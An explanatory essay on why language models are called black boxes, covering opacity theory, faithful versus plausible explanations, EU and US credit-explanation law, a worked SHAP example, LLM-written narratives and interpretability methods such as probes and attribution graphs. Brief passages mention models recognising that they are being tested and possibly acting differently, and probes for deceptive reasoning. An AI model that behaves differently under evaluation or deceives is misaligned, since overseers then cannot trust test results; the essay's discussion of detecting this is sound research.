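# Why AI systems are called black boxes, and whether alignment scores and natural-language explanations make them interpretable

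## What "black box" means when every number can be read

In artificial intelligence, a black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings they either cannot see or cannot understand. The term now mostly refers to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which take in text and continue it. People who rely on these models often want to know why one gave a particular answer, and so far nobody can fully explain it. Developers and researchers instead offer scores that summarize how safe or well behaved a model is, and explanations in ordinary language. Whether either makes a model understandable depends on what made it hard to understand.

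Engineers at the company that built a model can print every number stored in it and every number it computed on the way to an answer. With some care, they can also repeat the computation exactly. But they still cannot say why the model gave that answer and not another.

### From text to numbers to the next word

A language model does one job over and over. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text.

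Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model looks up each token in a table to get a list of numbers, usually several thousand long. From then on, it works only with these lists, one for each position in the text.

The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often many dozens. Each layer first mixes information from the lists at earlier positions into the list at each position. This step, called attention, means that the list for "it" can take on information from the noun that "it" refers to. The layer then puts each list through more multiplication and addition and adds the result to the list. The output of one layer is the input of the next. An *activation* is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer and one position for a particular input. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that develops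 Claude, describes the same process as words going in, long lists of numbers in the middle, and words coming out.

After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final position to compute a score z for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the scores to probabilities with a fixed formula. The probability of token i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j, so every probability is positive and they add up to 1. Software picks a token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a 300-token answer takes 300 rounds.

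All this multiplying and adding uses another set of numbers, the *weights*. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, while the activations are computed afresh each time. Printed in 14-point type, the weights of a model with 200 billion of them would cover 46 square miles, roughly the area of San Francisco, according to *Meet the new biologists treating LLMs like aliens*, an MIT Technology Review article reposted by Lifeboat Foundation. A model with 100 layers that computes 10,000 activations per token in each layer would produce a billion activations from a 1,000-token prompt before the first word of the answer appears.

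The model is obscure because nobody chose each weight for a reason, and size alone would not make it so. Training begins with random weights. Software runs the model on some text and checks how much probability it gave to the token that came next. It then uses calculus to find, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would have raised that probability, and makes the change. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text, and developers usually add later rounds that reward answers which people or other models rate highly. The trained model works, but it has no equivalent of the line an ordinary loan program may contain to refuse applicants below a certain income, which an auditor can look up. Any regularity the model has learned is typically spread over many weights, and each weight plays a part in many regularities.

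### A sealed box and an open one

The phrase comes from engineering, where it had a slightly different meaning. Glanville (2017), in *Darkening the Black Box*, credits the idea to a thought experiment by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell and its prominence to W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, describes the problem as it arose in electrical engineering. An engineer has a sealed box with input and output terminals. He may apply any voltage to the input and observe the output, and must deduce what he can about the contents. Ashby adds that the problem sometimes arose literally, when a secret, sealed bomb-sight went wrong and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it back for repair or scrap it.

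According to Ashby, the engineer's only data are a dated record of input and output states, and everything knowable about the box comes from rearranging that record. In his example, the box has two input settings and four possible output readings. He uses a 17-step record to fill in a table showing which reading follows which under each setting. The behaviour is perfectly regular, so the table can be used to predict the next reading. One of its eight cells is empty, however, because that combination never came up. Different machinery that behaved the same way would produce the same table.

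If nobody can open a box, this is all anyone can know about it. Glanville concludes that the test of an account of the box is whether it is viable, meaning that it works, not whether it is true. But a language model's developer can open the model, so an account of what happened inside is either right or wrong, even when it is hard to check.

In computing, "black box" now refers both to systems that are hidden and to systems that are open but not fully understood. Scientific American's *Why We Need to See Inside AI's Black Box* begins with the more familiar meaning, in which a developer hides the algorithm, the training data or the finished model from users, often to protect intellectual property. In a "glass box", all three are open to anyone. Researchers sometimes call parts of glass boxes black boxes too, because they do not fully understand how the learned system works.

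### Who is kept in the dark, and what would help

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in machine learning: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical expertise, and the scale and complexity of learned systems. The distinction is useful because each source keeps different people from understanding the system and calls for a different remedy.

When a company keeps an AI system secret, customers, competitors and often regulators can't examine it, though the company's own engineers can see everything. The company can solve this by disclosing the system to the public or to an inspector who promises confidentiality.

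Most people, including most of those who make decisions about AI, lack the expertise to read code. A judge or loan applicant given the complete code of even a simple scoring program might learn nothing from it. Education helps, and so does a competent intermediary who can read the code for them.

Scale and complexity make AI systems opaque to everyone, including the people who build them. Training adjusts a huge number of weights at once, and nothing in that process makes the resulting steps match the size and kind of steps in which people reason. Burrell's examples, a spam filter and a network that recognises handwritten digits, were tiny by present standards but already showed this mismatch. Only research can reduce it. TechSpot describes a small but growing group of researchers who study language models as biologists study an unfamiliar organism, by observing behaviour, tracing internal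 signals and mapping which regions do what.

These remedies do not substitute for one another. When a company publishes a model's weights, it ends part of the secrecy but leaves the model just as complex. A regulator who obtains the weights can read every number but still has to work out what the numbers do together. Someone who uses a closed model over the internet, like Ashby's engineer, has only a record of inputs and outputs. Better methods for interpreting activations will not help that person until the company grants access or does the analysis itself.

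### Kroll's objection

Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that no system, however complex, is wholly inscrutable. Kroll considers it a category error to call a system a pure black box, because doing so treats a tool as if it had no makers. People built the system for a purpose, chose among alternatives and judged the result good enough to use. Others can examine those decisions by asking who set the requirements, which designs the makers rejected and why, and how they know that the system meets the requirements in operation. Kroll calls this intensional understanding, a term from logic, where an intensional definition gives the rule for membership of a set.

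Its counterpart, extensional understanding, comes from measuring inputs, outputs and outcomes. Kroll's main example is COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica audited it from outside and found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. Kroll notes that this gap follows mathematically from local arrest rates by race and the design requirement that a given score mean the same risk for everyone. Neither finding the gap nor explaining it required tracing how the program computed individual scores.

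Kroll also rejects the argument from complexity, saying that complexity is a choice and that aircraft systems are complex but still come with robust guarantees. If an operator applies a learning algorithm to a heap of data without asking what the result should capture, and then finds the product unintelligible, he calls that malpractice. He also distrusts explanations of individual outputs because they tend to be "just-so" stories, they accompany wrong answers as readily as right ones, and people are already inclined to believe a machine.

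This seems right as an argument about responsibility. "Nobody understands it" is no excuse for deploying a system where its failures hurt people. But Kroll also writes that the mechanisms of a system can always be examined and explained. Engineers can examine everything in a language model, but they have not yet learned to explain it. Kroll concedes most of this in his own paper, writing that learned systems are generally difficult to understand at a mechanistic level, that audits cannot guarantee to uncover a system's mechanisms, and that how to test machine-learning systems from the inside is "far from settled".

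His two routes are also less useful for a general-purpose language model than for the scoring systems he mostly had in mind. A credit score has one purpose, so one can ask whether each feature belongs in it. Kroll would reject a model that judged borrowers by their clothes, however well clothes correlated with income. A chatbot's purpose is to be useful for almost any request, which hardly narrows down why it gave one answer to one person. Outcomes cover only the cases somebody has tried. Ashby's empty cell is a serious problem when the possible inputs are all the texts anyone might type, and a more serious one if a model can recognise a test and act differently in it. This is a real possibility, since Anthropic reports signs, from descriptions of activations, that its models recognise that they are being tested more often than their written output shows.

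### Behaviour, state and mechanism

An account of a language model can describe what the model does, what information it holds, or how one thing inside it causes another. People easily mix these up, which causes much of the confusion about alignment scores and natural-language explanations.

A model's *behaviour* is the relation between its inputs and outputs. Suppose someone gives a model the first line of a couplet and asks for the second. If the model's line rhymes nine times out of ten, that is a fact about its behaviour, and anyone with access to the model could establish it by asking enough times.

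*State* is the information that the model holds internally at a given moment, as its activations encode it. Anthropic gives an example with a couplet that its model Claude Opus 4.6 completed. Descriptions of the activations indicated that the rhyme word, "rabbit", was present before the model had written its way to the end of the line. The output alone could not have shown this, since a model that came upon "rabbit" at the last moment would have written the same line. (A second language model produced the descriptions, and Anthropic warns that such descriptions can be wrong.)

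*Mechanism* is the chain of causes by which a model's internal states produce one another and finally the output. One claim about mechanism would be that the early presence of "rabbit" made the model choose the words leading up to it. Finding "rabbit" in the activations does not establish this, because a model may hold information that it doesn't use for the task. To test the claim, a researcher needs to remove or replace "rabbit" in the activations and see whether the rest of the line changes as predicted.

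Answering a question such as "why did it refuse my application?" requires knowing the mechanism that produced the refusal. A safety score computed from test answers measures the system's behaviour, so it can't answer that question, however precise it is.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Explanations in ordinary language are usually meant to say why a model produced its output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes *plausible* explanations, which convince people, from *faithful* ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. Suppose a lending model refuses an applicant because of her postcode. "Her income is low for a loan of this size" would be a plausible explanation, but it is not why the model refused her. "The postcode counted against her, and her income made no difference" is faithful, though a loan officer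 may find it harder to believe.

It is easy to build a system whose explanations are convincing but not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point to models with an extra component that is trained on human-written explanations to produce its own. The component learns to write text that sounds like a good explanation, but nothing in its training ties that text to what the model did. They consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case, worse than no explanation, because the judge relies on it to make a decision.

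Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even careful readers cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation matches the model's process, because anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can supply a set of correct explanations to compare others against, so when people rate explanations, they measure how plausible the explanations seem.

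An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words supposedly responsible for each output. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though every highlight misrepresents the model. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps users reach their goal, as separate from plausibility and faithfulness, and warns that a persuasive explanation can give people unjustified confidence in an output.

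Faithfulness therefore needs tests that don't rely on human opinion. Jacovi and Goldberg identify the assumptions behind the tests in use but do not endorse them. If an explanation names certain words as decisive, deleting those words should change the output. Similar inputs that get similar outputs should get similar explanations. Two models that always give the same outputs should get the same explanation, on the assumption that they must reason the same way. That last assumption looks doubtful. A calculator and a printed table of sums agree on every sum in the table but arrive at the answers differently, so different explanations of the two would be correct.

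Few methods would pass such tests on every input, and Jacovi and Goldberg think it is unproductive to demand this. A readable explanation is far simpler than the computation it describes, so it must leave things out and will be wrong on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose asking instead which models, tasks and kinds of input a method is faithful enough to rely on for. A method might do well on the sentiment of film reviews and badly on question answering, so a user considering a single decision needs to know which of these her case resembles.

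## What the law and the people affected ask to have explained

How faithful an explanation must be, and what it must be faithful to, depends on how someone wants to use it. Suppose a bank uses a model to predict which loan applicants will default, and refuses a woman a loan because the model puts her risk at 40%. The woman, the loan officer who must decide whether to follow the prediction, and the bank's regulator all want to know why, but for different reasons.

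### Four uses for an explanation

If the applicant wants to contest the refusal, she needs the bank's actual reasons and the data it held about her, so she can check for a mistake or for something the bank had no right to consider. A plausible but unfaithful explanation would lead her to waste her appeal arguing about the wrong factor.

If she instead accepts the refusal and wants a better chance next time, the most useful explanation is a counterfactual, which states what change in her data would have changed the outcome. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an applicant who was refused on an income of £30,000 and would have got the loan on £45,000. She can act on this without knowing anything else about the model, if she can make the change and the bank still uses a similar model when she reapplies. But it is a poor basis for a challenge,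 because the bank could truthfully tell her that £45,000 would have been enough without mentioning that people in another postcode got the loan on £30,000.

The loan officer has to decide whether to rely on the prediction. An explanation of it helps him if he knows that one of the reasons is wrong, such as a debt the applicant repaid last week. But he mostly needs facts that an explanation of one output doesn't contain, such as how often the model has been wrong about similar applicants.

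The regulator supervises the whole system and wants to know what data went into it, how it performs for different groups, where it fails and who can stop it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish global explanations, which describe a model's general patterns, from local ones, which identify the inputs behind a single output. They think global explanations matter mainly to developers, validators and regulators, and local ones to individual customers. A regulator could read a thousand accurate refusal letters one by one and miss a pattern of discrimination that appears only when they are analysed together.

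### The right to an explanation in EU data-protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), she can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only recital 71, in the preamble, explicitly mentions a right to an explanation of the decision.

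In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided what the law requires to be explained. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked for the logic behind the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information she received indicated very good credit standing, although the assessment had found her unable to afford €10 a month.

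The Vienna court's expert thought CK should get the data about her, the mathematical formula, her value on each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores computed by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

The Court of Justice held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making worked and of its result. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this requirement. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find a counterfactual explanation sufficiently transparent, one that tells CK to what extent a change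 in her data would have led to a different result. It also held that a company is not excused from explaining the operations because they are complex.

The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is merely plausible. "Equal weighting" was easy to understand, but if a different calculation led to the refusal, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain that calculation. The Court added that the company must explain any difference between the two results.

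CK may still be unable to tell whether the explanation is true. The Court did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum, and said that her right to check her personal data comes from a different part of Article 15. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The Court ruled out Austria's rule generally denying access where it would compromise a trade secret. The authority or court may therefore be able to check an explanation that the applicant can't. This procedure addresses secrecy, but it does not help when the company cannot explain its own model.

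A company can't escape these rules just by buying the score from someone else. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects*, the Court held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. If a bank employee actually weighs the score against other evidence, Article 22 may not protect the applicant.

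The GDPR may change. The European Commission proposed a package of amendments to EU digital law in November 2025, and PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reported in May 2026 that Parliament was still working on the data protection part. The Court's reading stands unless legislators amend these articles.

### The AI Act and the 2026 delay

The EU's AI Act regulates systems as well as individual decisions. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that evaluate people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).

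Articles 13 and 14 are for the people who use and oversee such systems. Under Article 13, the provider must make the system transparent enough for the deployer, here the bank, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, guard against relying on it too readily, and override or stop it. A provider can meet these requirements without tracing how the model's internal states produce an output.

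Article 86 gives the person affected a right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role the AI system played in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit scoring, if the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be fully automated, so she has this right even if a loan officer made the final choice based on a score. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

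The EU delayed part of the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and the Act's general starting date remains 2 August 2026, according to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*.

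Articles 13 and 14 are in Section 2 of that chapter, so they apply to credit-scoring systems from December 2027. A system already on the market by then will generally have to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that it has applied since August 2026.

A bank could still argue that there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover until December 2027, because Article 6, the rule for classifying systems as high-risk, is in the delayed part of Chapter III. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators could have delayed Article 86 when they rewrote the timetable but did not. Her argument seems stronger, but until a court settles the point, the GDPR is her safer route if the decision was automated.

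### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since long before machine learning. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a creditor who refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The creditor cannot just say that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

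The regulation's official commentary on scoring systems requires the reasons to be factors that the system actually scored, and the creditor may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. But the creditor doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable. The letter may help her spot an error in her file, but she won't learn how much longer she would have had to live at her address to be approved.

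In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said that creditors must give specific reasons for refusing credit, even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. In a second circular, 2023-03, it warned creditors not to tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it was not the real one. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*.

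The rule that reasons must be specific and accurate still applies, even though the circulars have been withdrawn. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift* (2025) reports that the bureau regards such guidance as generally non-binding and as creating no substantive rights. Applicants have lost a clear official statement that complexity is no excuse, but that conclusion was based on the rule itself.

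### One refused loan in Shapley values

To find out which reasons to give, a lender can use SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a method that divides a prediction among the input features. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which it was among the explanation methods that British financial firms used most. SHAP is based on Lloyd Shapley's work in game theory on how to share a team's winnings when each member's contribution depends on who else is playing. It treats the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings.

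Suppose the refused applicant has a short credit history and high debt. Without either piece of information, the predicted risk of default is 10%, the average for all applicants. With the short history alone it is 20%, with the high debt alone it is 16%, and with both it is 40%. Together the two features add 30 percentage points, which SHAP has to divide between them.

How much each feature adds depends on which comes first. If the short history comes first, it raises the risk from 10% to 20%, and the debt then adds another 20 points. If the debt comes first, it adds only 6 points and the history adds 24. SHAP averages each feature's contribution over both orders.

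| Order | Short history adds | High debt adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| History first | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Debt first | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 17 | 13 | 30 |

With more features, the average covers every possible order. For n features, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs through every set of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the prediction when only those features are known. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is how much i changes the prediction when it is added to S. The resulting values always add up to the total, and a feature that never changes v gets zero. Thirty features have over a billion subsets, so software usually estimates the values or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

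The bank might sum up the result as "mainly your short credit history". This is a fair reading of 17 against 13, but it leaves out the combined effect of the history and the debt. The history adds 10 points by itself and the debt adds 6. The other 14 points, the largest share, arise only because the applicant has both, and SHAP gives each feature half of them.

Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 25%. If she brought her debt down to an ordinary level, her risk would fall to about 20% and she would get the loan. The letter instead points her to her credit history, which she can lengthen only by waiting. Suppose a second bank's model always adds 17 points for a short history and 13 for high debt. Her SHAP values would be the same there, but paying down the debt would only lower her risk to 27%, and the bank would still refuse her. She can't tell from the SHAP values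 which bank she is dealing with, but she could from a counterfactual.

Some versions of SHAP report the effects of pairs of features separately, which would reveal the 14 points. But 30 features make 435 pairs, and somebody still has to decide which to mention.

### What else can go wrong with SHAP

The bank also has to choose how to calculate the prediction "when only those features are known". Most models can't run with a missing value, such as the applicant's debt, so the software fills it in with values from other applicants and averages the predictions. The SHAP values will differ depending on whether the bank uses all applicants for this or only successful ones. Neither choice is wrong, but the first compares the applicant with everyone who applied, and the second with those who succeeded.

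How the software picks the values also matters. If it picks them at random, it may create impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history, and the SHAP values then partly reflect how the model scores them. If it picks only values that fit the known features, SHAP can assign importance to a feature that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model uses only debt, but people with short credit histories usually have more of it. Learning that an applicant has a short history then raises her expected debt and therefore her expected risk, so SHAP attributes part of her risk score to her history. A lender who cited that history in a refusal letter under Regulation B would be giving a factor that the system never scored.

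Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that these explanations may be unfaithful to the model and can be unstable, so that a small change in the input produces a drastically different explanation. They also cite Bordt and colleagues (2022), who argue that such methods fail in adversarial settings because they are ambiguous and open to manipulation. A refused loan is an adversarial setting because the bank chooses the method, the comparison group and the number of features to report, and it would prefer an explanation that is hard to challenge.

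### From SHAP values to a paragraph

Few applicants would know how to use a table of SHAP values. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that turns the values into prose. One part, NARRATOR, writes the explanation, and another, GRADER, scores it. Both use the language model GPT-4o.

The software computes SHAP values and keeps only the features with the largest ones. It gives the language model each feature's name, value and contribution, with a brief description of what the original model predicts. The user can add a few sample paragraphs in the style she wants. In one example, the original model predicts house prices, and the SHAP values are $16,382.07 for 2,090 square feet of living space and $16,216.99 for a second floor of 983 square feet. The language model writes that the living space raises the predicted price by about $16,400 and that the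 second floor adds about $16,200.

The language model receives only the list and has no access to the price model. Zytek explains in MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language* that this restriction limits its opportunities to introduce errors. The rewriting adds units, sensible rounding and a readable order, and it probably helps people follow the SHAP values. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), users answered comprehension questions about credit decisions correctly more often with such narratives than with SHAP values alone.

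But the language model can't recover information that SHAP left out. For the refused loan, it would receive "short history, 17" and "high debt, 13". These numbers don't show that 14 of the points come from the combination, so anything the model wrote about the combination would be a guess, even if it were right. It would also receive no information about features left off the list.

The prose can also contain claims that came from neither SHAP nor the model. One sample narrative explains a prediction that a child will fail a class partly by saying that "male students tend to be more likely to fail", which a SHAP value for one child does not establish. Zytek and colleagues would like a later version to add rationalisations. If a house's predicted price is higher because it dates from 1930, the narrative might say that older houses in that market have better building materials. This could be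 true of houses, but nobody has checked whether it has anything to do with the model.

GRADER marks each narrative on four measures, which the researchers weighted so that each counts for up to 4 points. These are some of the average scores:

| How the narratives were written | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no sample narratives | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 |
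| GPT-4o, one hand-written and three generated samples | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4o, five hand-written samples | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 |
| Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, with samples | 0.98 | 1.64 | 3.91 | 3.81 |

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the SHAP values. A narrative can score 4 even if the SHAP values misrepresent the model, because GRADER doesn't check the narrative against the model itself. By this measure GPT-4o does well, though it makes more mistakes as its writing gets closer to the desired style. Each narrative scores either 0 or 4, so the smaller model's average of 0.98 means that GRADER judged only about a quarter of its narratives accurate. This is worrying because those narratives were among the most fluent in the study, so a reader couldn't tell from the writing which ones were accurate.

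GRADER makes mistakes. It matched human labels on 96% of 50 test narratives, but it gave one group of narratives about malware in PDF files an average accuracy of zero. Zytek and colleagues suspect this was because the narratives used words such as "larger", which GRADER could not check without knowing the size of a typical file. The researchers had once proposed a middle grade for narratives that are accurate but misleading, but dropped it because neither people nor language models could apply it consistently. A sentence like "Mainly your short credit history" would have needed that grade.

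### Would such a letter satisfy the law?

In the United States, a letter based on SHAP values might meet the legal requirement if the lender is careful. The commentary to Regulation B accepts methods that compare an applicant's points on each factor with the average for other applicants. For a simple scorecard, which adds up the points for each factor, a SHAP value is exactly this difference. SHAP extends the method to models in which factors interact, but the principal reason is then harder to identify. The letter should name both history and debt, because debt accounts for 13 of the 30 points.

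The GDPR requires more. The applicant must be able to understand which of her data the bank used, and she may not learn this from a list of the top few features. She also needs to know the procedure, including the score at which the bank refuses people. The Court of Justice did not discuss SHAP, but it suggested disclosing how changes in the applicant's data would have changed the result, which SHAP values don't show. A better letter would include the data the bank used, the 40% risk it predicted, the 25% limit above which it refuses applicants, and the fact that either a longer history or lower debt would have brought her below that limit. The bank can find such changes by running the model again with different inputs, and a court could check them the same way.

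Under Article 86 of the AI Act, the applicant can ask what role the system played in the decision. That depends on what the loan officer did with the score, so no analysis of the model would be enough on its own.

### Models that fall short of the duty

Bank supervisors face a related problem when they judge whether a bank should use a model at all. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed model risk guidelines from five countries. The Bank for International Settlements published their paper, but the views in it are their own. Few of the guidelines mention explainability, but many include requirements that depend on it. For example, banks must document a model's logic, and independent validators must judge whether the model is conceptually sound. On a strict reading, deep neural networks may not meet these requirements.

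The problem is worse when a bank buys the model from another company. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates does not let firms treat a model they bought as fit for purpose unless they fully understand it. American guidance is more lenient and lets banks rely more on testing how outputs respond to changes in inputs and on comparisons with other models.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would allow models that miss the standard by a limited amount if they perform clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. Banks would have to test these models often for stability, monitor their outputs, keep people in charge and install automatic cut-offs for extreme situations. When banks use such models to calculate their required capital, supervisors could restrict them to certain kinds of risk or set a minimum for the result.

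This trade-off is sensible for supervision, where good test results can partly make up for a missing explanation, but it does little for an applicant who has been refused. A bank supervisor's waiver would not exempt the bank from the GDPR or Regulation B, and the applicant can't use evidence that the model is right about most people to contest her own refusal.

Even the counterfactual would be harder to give if a bank used a language model to decide on loans. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that these models pick tokens partly at random, so their output may vary when the input stays the same. The bank might only be able to say truthfully that, with lower debt, the model would have approved her eight times out of ten.

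### Inputs, outputs and nothing in between

SHAP values are computed entirely from a model's outputs on chosen inputs, so Ashby's engineer could have computed them for his sealed box. Two models that always give the same outputs will have the same SHAP values if the software fills in missing features in the same way, even if the models work differently inside. SHAP values, and prose explanations written from them, therefore describe only the model's behaviour.

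They can still support the causal claim that a different debt figure would have led to a different prediction. This is often the claim that matters to someone contesting a refusal or trying to improve their chances. When the Court of Justice wrote of a right to an explanation of the "mechanism" involved, it meant the procedure that led from CK's data to her result, and it said that describing every step would not be enough. The mechanism inside the model matters more to a supervisor who wants to know what the model will predict for applicants unlike any that the bank has tested.

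## The difference between a model's state and its mechanism

Two programs each take a number x and output 2x + 1. Both first compute h = 2x and store it. Program A then adds 1 to h and outputs the result. Program B adds x to x + 1 and outputs the result, without using h.

For x = 3, h is 6 in both programs, and both output 7. Reading h doesn't show whether the output depends on it. Finding that out requires changing h while the program is running. Setting h to 0 makes A output 1, while B still outputs 7. Setting h to 10 makes A output 11, as it would for x = 5, while B still outputs 7.

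The stored 6 is part of both programs' state, but it is part of the mechanism only in A, where it is used to produce the output. Researchers face the same problem with language models, except that they have to find h first, because none of the numbers is labeled.

### Reading a state with a probe

Researchers can look for information in a model by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from the model's activations. Suppose they want to know whether a model registers that a text is about Texas. They run the model on a few thousand texts, save the activations and label each text "Texas" or "not Texas". The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number in an activation by its own weight, adds up the products and predicts "Texas" if the total is above a threshold. Training sets the weights, and the researchers then test the probe on new texts. If the probe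 labels these accurately, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to read.

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's internal state, but not whether the model uses it. If the word "Texas" is in the prompt, a probe can probably find it in the early layers even if nothing later in the model depends on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, makes the same point about probes for deception. A probe may flag deceptive reasoning, but researchers still need an intervention to find out whether the flag is a false alarm.

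Interventions can mislead as well. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Eftekharizadeh also examined whether the identity of the endorsed option influenced the explanations the models gave afterwards. In one model, a pattern in the activations predicted the endorsed option with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Editing the activations along this pattern had a larger effect than editing them along a comparable random pattern.

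When Eftekharizadeh fitted a second pattern in the same way to scrambled labels, editing along it produced 61 to 76% of the same effect. Most of the effect therefore had nothing to do with which option the expert had endorsed, so it does not prove that the model was using that information. Changing almost anything at an important place in a model will disturb the output, so a good test checks for a particular change predicted in advance. Setting h to 10 is a better test of program A than setting it to 0, because only a program that uses h as 2x should output 11.

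### Tracing how a model gets from Dallas to Austin

The best-known test of this kind comes from Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. They gave it the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin". The model could have produced the same output by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or by simply associating Dallas with Austin after seeing similar sentences in training.

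To find out, the researchers drew an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which internal states contributed to which others and to the answer. Single neurons, the units inside each layer that compute one number each, are hard to use as the states in such a graph because a neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the method, replaced the neurons with a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder's units, called *features*, are inactive most of the time, and many of them respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas.

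Each feature computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and outputs zero if the sum is below a threshold. An active feature contributes a fixed pattern of numbers, scaled by how active it is, to the substitute's imitation of the neurons in its own layer and in later ones. Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ × (penalty for active features)

Here y is what the original neurons in a layer produce, ŷ is the substitute's imitation of it, and the sum runs over all layers. λ determines how strongly training favours few active features over close imitation. Without the penalty, the substitute might imitate the neurons more closely but would be just as hard to read as they are.

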